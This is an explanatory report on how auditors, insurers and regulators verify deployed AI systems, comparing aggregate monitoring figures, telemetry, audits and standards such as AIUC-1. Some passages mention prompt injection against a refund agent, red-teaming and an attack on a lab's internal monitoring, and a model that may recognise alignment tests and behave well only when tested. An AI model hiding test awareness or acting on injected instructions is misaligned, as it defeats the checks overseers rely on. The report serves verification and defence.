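# Auditing and insuring AI systems: what evidence outside verifiers need

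## Who checks AI systems, and what they can look at

Companies use AI systems to answer customers, write software and move money, and outsiders have to judge how much harm those systems might do. An auditor signs a statement about a system, an insurer promises to pay if it causes a loss, and a regulator decides whether the company behind it broke a rule. All three are verifiers, meaning they must judge an AI system that someone else runs. Verifiers depend on what the company shows them, which may be a count of suspected failures, the records behind the count, or a proof that the count is right.

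Several companies can be involved in one AI system. A developer trains the model, a model provider (often the same firm) serves it to customers, and a deployer uses it in a product. Most of these companies also run a monitor, which is software that reads the system's activity and flags suspected harm. The monitor is often an AI model itself.

The numbers used here come from a fictional example, in which a retailer runs a customer-service agent built on another firm's model. Each month the agent holds 1 million conversations (12 million a year), and a monitor flags 3,000 of them, or 0.3 per cent.

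### What each verifier wants to know about the retailer

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit as a systematic examination of an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims, which gives assurance that its statements are accurate or that it meets the relevant standards. An auditor therefore needs a claim or standard definite enough to check. An auditor with the logs can check "Our monitor flags 3,000 conversations a month" by recounting, but nobody can check "Our agent is safe" until someone defines "safe". Brundage and colleagues note that if a company claims only that it thought about safety before launch, confirming the claim is worth little, and they want auditors to hold companies to outside standards as well.

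Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) explain in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* that an audit in business accounting checks whether the statements are accurate, while assurance also examines the processes that produce the records. By these definitions, recounting the retailer's 3,000 flags is an audit, and asking who can change the monitor's settings, and whether anyone did in March, is assurance. Writers on AI don't use the two words consistently, and the audits that Brundage and colleagues propose include both kinds of check.

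An insurer asks how much it will pay out, on average and at worst. For the average, *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) starts by multiplying the cost of an incident by its probability per unit of activity and by the exposure, which is the amount of activity that could produce a loss. For the retailer, the exposure is 12 million conversations a year. The worst case matters separately because the insurer has to survive it. A hundred claims of $10,000 add up to the same sum as a single claim of $1 million, but an insurer that faces the single claim must hold far more capital in reserve. Solvency rules typically base that capital on the loss a firm would expect in only one year out of 200. The 3,000 flags don't enter either calculation directly, because the insurer pays only when a customer claims, and a claim can be large even if the conversation was never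 flagged.

A regulator asks whether the company met a duty. Suppose a rule obliged the retailer to have a person read every flagged conversation within a week. The regulator would want the dated review records. The 0.3 per cent would hardly matter, because the retailer could break the rule while flagging a tenth as many conversations or comply while flagging ten times as many. Brundage and colleagues say that governments seldom carry out audits themselves. They would have governments set standards, enforce them after a violation and rely on private auditors for the examination, as some laws already do. Several of them work for organisations that evaluate AI systems, so they have an interest in that division of labour. They argue that private firms can pay specialists more and that spreading the authority makes politically motivated investigations less likely, and these reasons are still worth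 taking seriously.

### What the company knows and the verifier does not

The retailer knows that it changed the agent's instructions last week and which complaints its staff closed without reading. An outsider with only a questionnaire knows neither, which leads to two problems that insurance economists call adverse selection and moral hazard.

Adverse selection happens before the contract is signed. An insurer that charges everyone the same price attracts riskier customers, because responsible firms correctly judge that the price is too high for them and decline. Trout and colleagues describe two voice agents that handle financial advice and look much alike from outside, though only one has good output filters and human oversight. As an invented example, suppose the careful firm would cost an insurer $20,000 a year on average and the careless one $80,000. An insurer that cannot tell them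 apart charges both $50,000. The careful firm works out that it is overpaying by $30,000 and leaves. The insurer now collects $50,000 from a customer who costs it $80,000, and if it raises the price to match, it drives away the next most careful firm in the pool.

Moral hazard arises after the contract is signed, when a policyholder takes more risk because someone else will bear the loss. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026), which models insurance for AI agents mathematically, gives the example of insured users who move their agents into higher-stakes work. The retailer might buy cover for mistaken refunds and then raise the limit on refunds the agent can approve on its own from $50 to $500.

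The firm that supplies the agent can also become less careful. In the model, a provider's spending on safety, *s*, lowers the probability of failure, *p(s)*. A provider that bears the losses weighs the cost of safety against *p(s)* times the expected loss, so it has a reason to spend. If insurance pays for everything and nobody can hold the provider to account, only the cost of safety remains in its calculation, so it spends as little as it can. This result comes from a model, not from observing real providers, but it is why the paper argues that they should keep some liability.

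The current size of the knowledge gap is hard to determine. Trout and colleagues compare two surveys. Nearly half of the Lloyd's underwriters in one thought their policyholders managed AI risk adequately, while only one in five businesses in the other reported a mature model for governing autonomous agents. This is limited evidence that underwriters are too optimistic, because "adequate" is a lower bar than "mature" and the surveys had different respondents. Underwriters may also have been describing clients they had already screened, which Trout and colleagues concede, though they doubt it explains the whole difference.

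Auditors and regulators face a similar problem, even though they don't sell insurance. A careless developer can make the same claims as a careful one while spending less on safety work. Brundage and colleagues call this adverse selection too, with the buyers of AI systems in the insurer's place.

### The raw evidence

Raw evidence is the underlying material, before anyone has summed it up. Brundage and colleagues catalogue several dozen types that a developer could open to an auditor. Sorted a little differently, they come to this:

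- The system itself. An auditor can put questions to it through the ordinary interface, or test a version with few safety measures, which shows what could happen if those measures failed. Deeper access reaches the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and its internal activity as it computes an answer.
- Records of the system at work: transcripts, logs of every call the agent makes to other software, and its chain of thought, the text that a model writes while reasoning before it answers or acts.
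- Technical documents, such as the standing instructions given to the model, the results of earlier tests and the accounts of how much computing power went into which training run.
- The paper trail of decisions, from board minutes and incident reports down to approval emails.
- People. Auditors can interview engineers and executives, sit in on meetings or follow a piece of work from start to finish.
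- Complaints and warnings from users and outside researchers.

These do not substitute for each other very well. A transcript would show that the retailer's agent refunded an order twice, but to learn that a manager had raised the refund limit over an engineer's objection, a verifier would need the email or the engineer's account.

No single company holds all the evidence, either. The retailer has the transcripts and the complaints. The model provider has the weights and the telemetry, which is the usage and configuration data that a system records automatically as it runs. According to Trout and colleagues, a provider's telemetry could include which model version a customer uses, whether content filters are on, how often the provider blocks the customer's requests, and which tools the agent calls and in what order. An auditor of the retailer could read all 1,000,000 conversations and still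 be unable to tell whether next month's version of the model will behave like this month's. For this reason, Brundage and colleagues argue that an audit of a company that builds on someone else's model is fully credible only if somebody has audited the model too. Their proposal covers developers but not firms like the retailer, and it grades audits in four AI Assurance Levels, with more access at each level.

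### Taking a number apart

Most verifiers will see much less than that list. They are more likely to get an aggregate monitoring measure, which is a count, rate or score over many uses of a system, without the individual records. The retailer's 0.3 per cent is one such measure, and it has five parts: the event counted (a flagged conversation), the denominator (all conversations), the monitor that does the counting, the period (a month) and the scope (the whole customer service). Changing any of these can change the number even if the agent's behaviour stays the same. The extra figures in this table are assumed, to illustrate the arithmetic.

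| Part changed | What the retailer counts instead | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,000 flags in 1,000,000 conversations | 0.3% |
| Event | Only the flags that a reviewer rates as serious, say 60 | 0.006% |
| Denominator | Customers, say 500,000, none of them flagged twice | 0.6% |
| Monitor | A lower threshold for flagging, which catches 9,000 conversations | 0.9% |
| Period | The worst day of a 30-day month, with 1,500 of the flags | 4.5% |
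| Scope | Only the 200,000 conversations about refunds, if every flag falls there | 1.5% |

The highest figure is 750 times the lowest, and none of them is false.

The same applies to published figures. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* reports possible signs of psychosis or mania in about 0.07 per cent of the users active in a week and in 0.01 per cent of messages. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Data Shows Hundreds of Thousands of Users Display Signs of Mental* converted these rates into about 560,000 people and 1.8 million messages a week, using the company's own totals without checking them. Those totals imply roughly 22 messages per user per week, and about three messages showing the signs from each affected user. Three is about a seventh of 22, which is why the message rate is about a seventh of the user rate. OpenAI, to its credit, published both rates, but a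 company could publish only the lower one without saying anything false.

Rates are harder to compare when they differ in both the unit counted and the event measured. Cyber Daily's *OpenAI says 1.2m users discuss suicide with ChatGPT every week* (2025) quotes OpenAI as saying that 0.15 per cent of weekly users show explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.05 per cent of messages contain explicit *or implicit* indicators of suicidal ideation or intent. The message rate covers a broader event, so readers can't calculate one figure from the other. Gizmodo nevertheless presented the message share as if it measured the same event as the user share, and Cyber Daily's headline described users who showed explicit signs of planning or intent as users who "discuss suicide".

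Counting incidents per unit of use instead of in total can also reverse a trend. Trout and colleagues report that an index of public AI incidents roughly doubled each year from 2023 to 2025, reaching about four times its starting level. Their index of usage grew by about 350 per cent a year over the same period, to about twenty times its starting level, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80 per cent. An insurer who charges by usage would look at the falling rate, while a regulator who has to deal with the victims would look at the rising total. Trout and colleagues warn that the data are noisy and that the indices combine very different things, so neither trend should carry much weight yet.

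OpenAI runs a monitor over its own staff's coding agents. According to the company's account, relayed by SecurityBrief New Zealand, the monitor covered tens of millions of runs in five months, about 1,000 conversations set off alerts of moderate severity, and no real conversation reached the highest severity. The alert rate is uncertain because "tens of millions" could mean 20 million runs, which would give 50 alerts per million, or 90 million, which would give about 11. Many of the alerts also came from red-teaming, in which employees deliberately try to provoke bad behaviour, so excluding those tests would lower the count. Someone who asked only about the most severe events would be told there were none.

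Someone makes these choices before the counting starts. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) places them in the planning stage of risk management, where an organisation decides the scope of the exercise and how to measure success or failure. OpenAI made them for its own figures, and the retailer would make them for its 0.3 per cent. At a minimum, then, a verifier has to ask for all five parts along with the number.

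People disagree about whether that is enough. Trout and colleagues think aggregates suffice for most purposes. They want insurers to use telemetry and anonymised totals from model providers for most of their smaller customers, and to keep hands-on audits for complex or high-risk ones. Brundage and colleagues hold that verifiers need direct access to systems, records and staff, in a secure setting, because outsiders cannot rely on what a company selects for them. A third view is that a summary suffices if the company can prove it correct without opening the records, for example with a zero-knowledge proof, which uses cryptography to show that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing anything else about the data. Some insurers have begun to exclude AI losses from their ordinary policies, which fits the view that the risk should stay excluded until someone can measure it.

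## The case for aggregate measures: how insurers would select and price AI risk

Some insurers understandably exclude AI losses because they cannot see what they would be covering. According to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, they don't know which models their clients run, what the clients use them for or how they govern them. Trout and colleagues accept that excluding AI from older policies is prudent, because insurers never charged for a risk those policies don't mention. But they want insurers to offer new policies that expressly cover AI losses, with prices based on test scores and usage data for the current system, so that insurers don't have to wait years for claims to accumulate.

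Cristian Trout, the lead author, works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells certification and insurance for AI agents and would profit from the market he recommends. The other contributors come from insurers, universities and AI developers, among others, but being listed doesn't commit them to every claim.

### Why old claims are a poor guide

A motor insurer prices next year's policies from past claims. It looks at how often similar drivers crashed and what the crashes cost, then adjusts a little as cars and roads change. The method works because next year's driving will be much like last year's.

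Trout and colleagues argue that AI agents change too fast for this. By the measure they cite, the length of tasks agents can complete on their own doubles roughly every four months, a 64-fold increase over two years. A claim can also take a year or more to affect prices, and by then the retailer may have switched models twice. Many disputes never reach the public record because the parties settle out of court.

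The figure of 64 is not a forecast of losses, because an agent that can do longer tasks may also do short ones more reliably, and incidents per unit of use may have been falling. The argument requires only that an old loss rate could be badly wrong in either direction, which seems hard to dispute.

Insurers can use decades of ordinary claims to estimate what an AI incident will cost. If a chatbot reproduces copyrighted text, the legal bill should be about the same as when an employee does it. Insurers cannot estimate how often incidents will happen in the same way, because employees and chatbots make different mistakes at different rates.

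Insurers have estimated frequencies from very little data before. Trout and colleagues point to commercial nuclear power, where early insurers estimated about one serious accident per 400 reactor-years. A government report of the time put the figure at one in 20,000, but a later study found that the insurers had the right order of magnitude. The precedent is encouraging, but a single good forecast is weak evidence of how often insurers get such estimates right.

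### What an underwriter would ask the retailer

An underwriter decides whether an insurer will offer cover and on what terms. Trout and colleagues propose that underwriters ask whether an agent deals with customers or only with staff, whether it recommends actions or carries them out, how much a person oversees it, how open-ended its work is, and whether it works alone or with other agents. They compare two certified agents, one trading at a brokerage and the other summarising documents inside a law firm. Both might run on the same model with the same safeguards, but a mistake by the trading agent could cost far more.

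They think some of the most useful information is who is responsible for AI risk, what that person can actually stop, and whether they can explain the agent's main safeguards. That person should know, for example, the "rule of two", which says that an agent should have at most two of these abilities: reading untrusted input, reaching private data, and sending information out or making important changes. Under this rule, an attacker who slips instructions into a message cannot use the agent both to find private data and to send it out. If the retailer's agent reads whatever customers type, looks up their orders and issues refunds, it has all three abilities, so an underwriter would want to know what the retailer does to limit the added risk.

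The underwriter would also ask about controls, including input and output filters, the ability to roll back a bad update, logs of incidents and near misses, and how often staff overrule the agent (the override rate). An override rate near zero could mean that the agent is nearly always right or that staff approve everything without reading it.

Forms with these questions are cheap, and insurers will keep using them. But Trout and colleagues note that policyholders often answer incorrectly, sometimes deliberately, and that an annual form misses changes during the year. They therefore want outside testers to examine the system itself repeatedly and give the insurer summary scores.

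### What each test can measure

Benchmarks are sets of questions or tasks that are the same for every system, so an underwriter can use their scores to compare many applicants quickly. But they are too general for pricing a particular deployment. The retailer's model might do very well on a test of factual accuracy and still get the retailer's warranty terms wrong.

For pricing, Trout and colleagues rely more on performance evaluations, in which testers build realistic tasks for one system and count how often it fails in ordinary use. In the retailer's case, they might simulate conversations with customers and count how often the agent promises something the warranty doesn't include. Air Canada has already lost money this way, when it had to honour a refund policy its chatbot had invented.

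Red teaming is a deliberate attempt to break the system. Testers might pose as customers and press the agent through a long conversation, because its refusals often weaken as the conversation goes on. Trout and colleagues would use the results to estimate how bad a failure could get. If the testers can extract a $50 refund but never another customer's data, the insurer can plan for smaller losses. The estimate depends on the testers' skill, since a real attacker may think of something they missed.

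In chaos testing, engineers deliberately introduce a fault into part of a system to see how the system responds. Netflix, Amazon and Google pioneered the practice for ordinary software. If the retailer had a second agent that tracked deliveries, a tester could make it report every parcel as lost and watch whether the refund agent raised an alarm or started issuing refunds.

The depth of these tests depends on how much access the company allows. Trout and colleagues suggest that insurers should offer meaningfully lower premiums for deeper access. Raw evidence therefore still has a role in their scheme, but a company can keep more of it private if it pays a higher premium to cover the insurer's uncertainty.

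They hope that someone will eventually combine the results into a single rating. American property insurers already use one for local fire protection, which scores communities from 0 to 105.5 on factors such as water supply, equipment and emergency communications. It descends from a 1915 schedule, so insurers have had a century of fires to check it against, but a rating for AI agents would start without such a record.

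### From scores to a premium

Trout and colleagues give a schematic formula for the price of a policy:

premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system × sector × accumulation) ÷ (1 − profit margin)

The first three terms multiply to give the expected loss, where severity is the average cost of an incident. The next three are adjustments. The system factor reflects the design of the agent and its safeguards, the sector factor reflects the business the agent works in, and the accumulation factor adds a charge for the risk that one cause produces losses for many policyholders at once.

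The formula comes without numbers, so all the inputs in the table below are invented, including the 12 million conversations from the retailer example.

| Term | Input | Running result |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 million conversations a year | 12 million conversations |
| Probability | 2 paid losses per 100,000 conversations | 240 losses |
| Severity | $1,500 a loss | $360,000 |
| System | 0.85 | $306,000 |
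| Sector | 1.2 | $367,200 |
| Accumulation | 1.3 | $477,360 |
| Profit margin | 15%, so divide by 0.85 | $561,600 |

Dividing by 0.85 makes the profit 15 per cent of the premium, or $84,240. The premium comes to just under five cents per conversation.

The rate of 2 losses per 100,000 conversations is the hardest input to get. Suppose testers simulate 10,000 conversations and the agent makes 4 false promises. If one false promise in 20 leads to a claim that the insurer pays, the rate is 2 paid losses per 100,000 conversations. But 4 is a small count, and a true rate anywhere from about 1 to 10 false promises per 10,000 conversations could produce it by chance. Across that range, the premium would vary from roughly $150,000 to $1.4 million.

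More testing can narrow this range. In a million simulated conversations, the testers would expect about 400 false promises, with a chance error of around 10 per cent either way. But testing cannot show how many of those promises would lead to paid claims, which depends on whether customers notice, complain and win. An insurer can learn that only from claims, so test scores can replace just part of the missing loss history.

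Another problem is that the system factor can count a safeguard twice. Trout and colleagues favour performance evaluations partly because these test a particular system with its own safeguards in place. If the retailer's output filter was on during the test, it has already lowered the measured failure rate, and a discount for the filter would credit it again. The factor makes more sense for things the test couldn't capture, such as how quickly the retailer can shut the agent down.

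Discounts of this kind are common in other types of insurance. Trout and colleagues report that cyber insurers take up to 25 per cent off for excellent security and that nuclear insurers have varied premiums by up to about 40 per cent based on engineering reports. Trout and colleagues also propose that insurers distinguish between safeguards of the same type. For example, some defences against instructions hidden in a message keep untrusted text away from the part of the system that decides what to do, which gives a firm guarantee. Others try to recognise suspicious text, and a clever attacker can get past them.

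The formula also has no term for the insurer's running costs, such as claims staff and brokers' commissions. An insurer would have to add them or accept that the 15 per cent is not all profit. Trout and colleagues call the formula schematic, so this omission is not a serious objection to the method.

### The model provider's data feed

Exposure can change faster than any other term. Suppose the retailer's agent handles 24 million conversations in the year. The expected losses, after the system and sector adjustments, rise from $367,200 to $734,400, while the insurer has collected $561,600. Insurers usually estimate exposure from a company's revenue or size, which may change little even when use of the agent grows this much.

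Trout and colleagues therefore want insurers to measure usage directly, much as commercial motor insurers collect driving data from vehicles. The model provider is best placed to supply this data, because every request to the model passes through its computers. The table shows how the main items in Trout and colleagues' list of possible telemetry would apply to the retailer.

| Telemetry | What an insurer could learn about the retailer |
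|---|---|
| Volume of use | Whether the agent handles more conversations than the premium assumed |
| Model version | Whether the agent still runs on the model that the testers examined |
| Content filters | Whether a safeguard that earned a discount is still on |
| Blocked requests | How often the provider's own safeguards stop something |
| Tool calls | How often the agent issues refunds, and whether it gets a person's approval when it should |
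| Ratio of text read to text written | Whether the agent has started doing a different kind of work |
| Replacement of access keys | Whether the retailer keeps up a basic security habit |
| Anonymised categories of output | Whether the agent has drifted from delivery questions into, say, financial advice |

No one at the insurer needs to read a conversation for any of this, though the retailer and its customers may still have to consent. Trout and colleagues add that rates of false answers are less sensitive than the details of a security breach, because the rates don't help attackers or identify anyone.

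An insurer would have to read these signals together, because the number of blocked requests can change while the retailer's agent behaves the same way. The number might fall because attackers have lost interest or because somebody switched the filter off. It might rise because there are more attacks or because the provider made its filter stricter for every customer on the same day.

Counts can also miss a change in the stakes. If the retailer raised the limit on refunds that the agent can approve alone from $50 to $500, the number of refund calls might not change, even though each mistake could now cost ten times as much. AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, sent to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, lists the maximum value of the transactions an agent can make among the exposures worth tracking. It also lists a change in transaction authority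 among the events that should prompt a new assessment. The retailer's insurer would want to know the limit and when it changes, but a provider that reported only the number of tool calls could not supply that information.

The law firm Browne Jacobson, in *Why continuous monitoring will define AI insurance*, says that monitoring may become a minimum condition for cover, and that companies without it may get lower limits or no policy. It also warns that the data could cause new disputes. If the retailer's dashboard showed false promises doubling in March and nobody acted until a customer sued in June, the insurer could use that data to argue that the retailer knew about the problem and failed to disclose it. A company that expects such an argument has a reason to monitor less, or at least to keep fewer records.

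### Audits first, data feeds later

Data feeds of this kind will take time to build, and insurers don't yet know which signals predict losses. Trout and colleagues therefore expect the market to develop in two stages.

In the near term, insurers would rely on frequent audits against a detailed standard. An auditor would first review the retailer's technical safeguards, working practices and legal policies. Testers would then repeat the performance evaluations or red teaming every quarter or so, and the auditor would check all the controls again each year. If the auditor found a problem, the retailer would have time to fix it before a second round. If the retailer didn't fix it, the insurer could charge more or decline to renew. These audits take a lot of labour, but insurers would learn from them which controls reduce losses and which tests predict claims.

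Later, insurers would use telemetry from model providers and cloud companies to cover many more customers at low cost. With the same inputs as the retailer, a small shop whose agent handles 100,000 conversations a year would pay a premium of $4,680, too little to fund many days of an auditor's time. If the shop's model provider could send the insurer a few figures each month, the insurer might be able to cover the shop profitably. Complex and high-risk customers would still have audits.

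The order matters because an insurer that went straight to the data feed would have no good way to tell which numbers mattered. Trout and colleagues propose that insurers inspect some customers closely to learn how to interpret aggregate data from the rest, which seems more defensible than relying on aggregates alone. The approach assumes that the lessons stay true long enough to be useful, which is hard to reconcile with their claim that AI risk changes within months. Repeating some of the audits would help but add expense.

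### The evidence from cyber insurance

Cyber insurers have already moved from annual questionnaires towards continuous scanning of their clients' networks, so Trout and colleagues look to them for evidence that close monitoring reduces losses. They compare loss ratios, the share of premiums paid out in claims, for the 20 largest cyber insurance groups in American regulators' data from 2018 to 2024. The quarter of insurers with the lowest ratios were consistently more than 20 per cent below the market, and 29 per cent below it on average. When ransomware attacks surged, the gap between the best and worst quarters of insurers widened from 53 percentage points in 2019 to 74 in 2020. Trout and colleagues conclude that better underwriting and loss control lead to fewer and lower claims.

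The figures have other possible explanations. An insurer that accepts only well-run companies will pay fewer claims even if it never helps anyone fix a weakness, and Trout and colleagues name this risk selection as one cause. The insurer may not care whether it found safe clients or made them safer, but a regulator would, because the companies that the insurer turned away still suffer attacks.

A low loss ratio can also come from high prices. If an insurer doubles its premiums and its claims stay the same, its loss ratio halves. Trout and colleagues argue that pricing cannot explain all the variation, but loss ratios alone don't show how much of it pricing explains.

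Luck could also explain some of the difference between quartiles, which rank the 20 insurers by their results, five to each. Even if all 20 were equally careful, some would have a good year, and the luckiest five would make up the top quartile. In a year with more large attacks, luck would spread the results further apart, just as skill would. The evidence for skill would be more convincing if the same insurers came out on top year after year. Trout and colleagues offer some support for skill by noting that Corvus and Beazley, two specialists that combine insurance with help on security, report similarly low ratios.

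Trout and colleagues also cite a survey of German businesses, in which losses among insured companies rose by about 70 per cent over four years while losses across the economy rose by 250 per cent. This comparison avoids the problem with prices because it measures losses directly, but it is still open to selection effects, since companies that buy cyber insurance may have been more careful to begin with. Trout and colleagues acknowledge that many scholars doubt cyber insurance reduces harm at all, partly because insured companies are more attractive targets for extortion.

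Taken together, the evidence makes it fairly likely that some cyber insurers choose or manage their clients better than others. It is much weaker evidence that continuous data caused the difference, and it concerns network security, where insurers have had decades to learn what to look for.

### AIUC-1, a standard with insurance attached

AIUC already sells something close to the audit stage. Goldman (2025) reported in *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?* that the company launched in July 2025 with a standard called AIUC-1, audits against it, and liability cover for customers and vendors when an agent causes harm. Its co-founder Rune Kvist compares the scheme to car insurance, where drivers pay less if their cars have airbags and anti-lock brakes. AIUC ties the price and availability of cover to the audit results, according to Insurance Journal (2025).

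AIUC-1 has 51 requirements and 130 controls, half of them mandatory, according to Limebear's *What is AIUC-1 and why it matters for enterprise AI trust*. Limebear writes for ElevenLabs, a voice-AI company that holds the certificate. The requirements cover data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and harm to society. A company first identifies and fixes any gaps. AIUC then tries to make the live system invent facts, leak data or misuse its tools. An auditor reviews the evidence and decides whether to certify. Schellman, an accredited audit firm, describes the same division of work, in which AIUC runs the tests and Schellman acts only as assessor.

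The process takes four to eight weeks, according to Limebear, and the certificate lasts 12 months. To keep it valid, a company needs new technical tests at least every three months, according to CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1*. An auditor reviews all the controls again each year, and AIUC can revise the standard every quarter.

AIUC's response to the Financial Stability Board describes a risk much like the retailer's, in which an agent attempts a refund it isn't authorized to make. The company would show the settings that restrict the agent to approved tools, its transaction limits, and its tool-call records. The company could also require a person to approve sensitive actions. Independent testers would then try to make the agent exceed its authority. An underwriter could use the test results alongside the documents, which show only what the company intended.

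Trout and colleagues compare AIUC-1 with three other standards and frameworks, and it is the only one of the four that requires a system to reach set scores in performance evaluations. It also prescribes specific safeguards against invented answers, which ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI, doesn't mention. Trout and colleagues list drawbacks of AIUC-1 too, describing it as rigid, burdensome and somewhat prone to change. AIUC employees disclose that they helped write the comparison, and the other contributors take no position on the standard's relative merits.

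In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the security specialist Zeltser points out that AIUC writes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. AIUC's founders reply that they would lose money if certified agents caused losses. That is partly fair, since an ordinary certifier has less to lose. But *AIUC-1 Explained*, by Mindgard, which sells AI security testing, says that AIUC earns commission on a partner insurer's business and doesn't carry the full risk itself. Zeltser also notes that AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", so the vendor decides which agent to certify, and a buyer should check that it is the one being sold.

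The first AIUC-1-backed policy for voice agents went to ElevenLabs (2026), which announced it on 11 February. The company's agents had gone through 5,835 technical tests in 14 risk categories, and ElevenLabs says the tests confirmed that the agents were robust. The announcement doesn't include the insurer's name, the price or the coverage limit. AIUC has said that its policies cover losses of up to $50 million, according to Coverager's *Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company raises $15 million*.

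The announcement also leaves out how many of the 5,835 tests the agents failed. That number alone wouldn't be enough to price the policy, because ElevenLabs describes the tests as adversarial simulations. If an agent failed 1 per cent of the tests, its insurer would still need to know how often real callers attack it and how often ordinary calls go wrong. AIUC's process produces an audit report with a full breakdown of results, so the insurer may well have seen much more than the public has.

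## The case for direct access: why auditors ask for transcripts, models and staff

Even a full breakdown of test results covers only what the testers thought to test. Suppose the firm behind the retailer's model skipped a safety check to meet a launch date. The scores wouldn't reveal this unless the omission happened to cause a failure during a test. An auditor could find it by comparing the launch plan with the test logs and talking to the engineer who ran the tests.

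Brundage and colleagues want auditors to do this kind of checking. They argue that publishing more information can't replace it, because companies have good reason to keep many safety details confidential and outsiders often lack the expertise to interpret them. Readers of published results also rarely learn the exact test conditions, or whether the company softened or withheld bad findings. Under their proposal, auditors would see the confidential material and publish a conclusion that others can rely on, much as financial auditors do.

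### Auditing the company as well as the model

Brundage and colleagues warn of "abstraction errors", in which an assessor examines one part of a system and draws a conclusion about the whole. A model can pass every test while its developer stores the weights on a badly protected server, or while staff work with a more dangerous version that customers never see. They therefore want auditors to examine the developer's software, its computing hardware and how it makes decisions. The audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to AI. In each area, auditors would measure the company against its own policies, the law and industry best practice.

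Suppose the retailer's model provider claims that it tests every new version for leaks of customer data before release. An auditor could try to match each release in the deployment logs to an earlier test result. If the logs showed 14 releases and the safety team had only 12 results, the auditor would ask about the other two. They might be emergency fixes that skipped the test with a manager's approval, which nobody could learn by questioning the current model.

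The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the developers' industry body, describes a narrower role for outsiders. It defines a "confirmatory" assessment as one that examines how a developer carried out its own tests and whether the results support its conclusions, and it says developers may choose when and how deeply to involve outsiders. Brundage and colleagues would let auditors define their own measures and widen the audit when they find something unexpected. In the example, a confirmatory assessor who received only the 12 test results might find all of them sound.

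Companies worry that deep access will leak trade secrets or help attackers. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material only to some of the auditors, on the company's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. Companies already accept similar terms with financial auditors, potential buyers and the security testers they hire to break into their networks.

### Four levels of assurance

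Brundage and colleagues base their four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) on how much confidence an audit justifies. The last column of this table is inferred from their descriptions.

| Level | What the auditor works with | What the auditor can judge | What could still go unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Some non-public information, with heavy reliance on what the company provides | Mainly the properties of a particular system | A risk elsewhere in the company, such as a model that only staff use |
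| AAL-2 | More non-public information and less reliance on the company's statements | Risks across the company | A false record that agrees with the other records |
| AAL-3 | Broader evidence, with fewer assumptions taken for granted | The company's systems, processes and risks, with more confidence than at AAL-2 | Skilled and deliberate deception |
| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to test for deception by the company | Whether the company has deceived the auditor about anything important | A danger that the company hasn't discovered either |

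Brundage and colleagues call AAL-1 the peak of current practice and recommend it for every frontier developer, meaning one whose models are at most a year behind the best. They want the leading companies to reach AAL-2 soon. AAL-3 and AAL-4 aren't yet technically or organisationally feasible, so they want funders to pay for research and trials.

The case for direct access is limited because verifiers most need raw evidence when a company might be lying, and neither of the levels available now can rule out a competent lie. Verifiers can still use them to catch careless work and exaggerated claims, which don't require anyone to forge a record.

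Deeper audits also take longer. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) lists short testing windows among the problems facing outside testers, who depend on companies to grant access voluntarily. Work inside companies has lasted from days to months. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, had one employee spend three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, is placing six people at OpenAI for four months, under terms that give OpenAI some control over access and publication.

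An audit's conclusion can become out of date within days if the company changes the model, the software around it or the safeguards. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to state the conditions each finding depends on, and want the finding to lapse automatically when those conditions no longer hold. They propose occasional deep reviews of things that change slowly, such as how a company makes decisions, along with extra reviews after incidents and automated monitoring of settings that change often. The insurers who want telemetry agree on the need for automated monitoring.

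### What a summary leaves out

A summary covers only what its designers thought to measure. The retailer's 3,000 flags might include abusive replies, false promises and leaked addresses because somebody listed those harms when setting up the monitor. If an insurer later wants to know whether the agent gives worse advice to customers who write poor English, the flag count won't help. The retailer could run a new analysis, but only if the insurer thought to ask for it. People who read transcripts sometimes notice problems that nobody had listed.

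A count also leaves out why a system acted as it did. Suppose the agent wrongly refunds 40 orders in one month. It may have misread the refund policy, customers may have tricked it with instructions hidden in their messages, or training may have rewarded it for ending conversations with a satisfied customer. These causes need different remedies, and some are more likely than others to affect other tasks. Transcripts and the agent's chain of thought would help auditors tell them apart, though a model's written reasoning isn't always a reliable account of why it acted. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) makes a similar argument, calling for auditors to look inside models as well as at their answers.

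Apollo's results for OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol need this kind of explanation. Forkast reports that Apollo found the model wrote about being in an alignment test in 16 per cent of samples, down from 43 per cent for a version of GPT-5.5. Recognising tests less often would be progress, since a model that recognises a test may behave well only for the test. But Apollo warned that the model might be recognising tests less often or just mentioning it less often, and the percentages alone don't show which.

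Even without test awareness, a result may not carry over to other settings. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how people could lose control of AI, says it is very difficult to make test results informative beyond the specific settings tested. Access to records of real use helps because the auditor can see how the model behaves outside a test.

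Some practices never appear in any record. The retailer's rules might require a person to read every flagged conversation, and its dashboard might show that staff reviewed all of them. An employee could explain that on busy Fridays the team marks the whole list as reviewed without reading it. Staff may keep quiet if their manager chose them for the interview, so auditors would want to choose some of the interviewees themselves. They could also check the timestamps to see whether staff marked hundreds of conversations as reviewed in the same second.

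### Why testing the finished model may come too late

Outside testers have usually examined models shortly before release. In a post of 29 September 2026, Apollo Research argued that this is too late. Developers save many versions of a model, called checkpoints, during training, and outside testers usually examine only the last. According to Apollo, tests of the final checkpoint could not have caught problems like that summer's attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, because the behaviour arose much earlier in development. Apollo wants developers to admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors with the same level of access as an employee.

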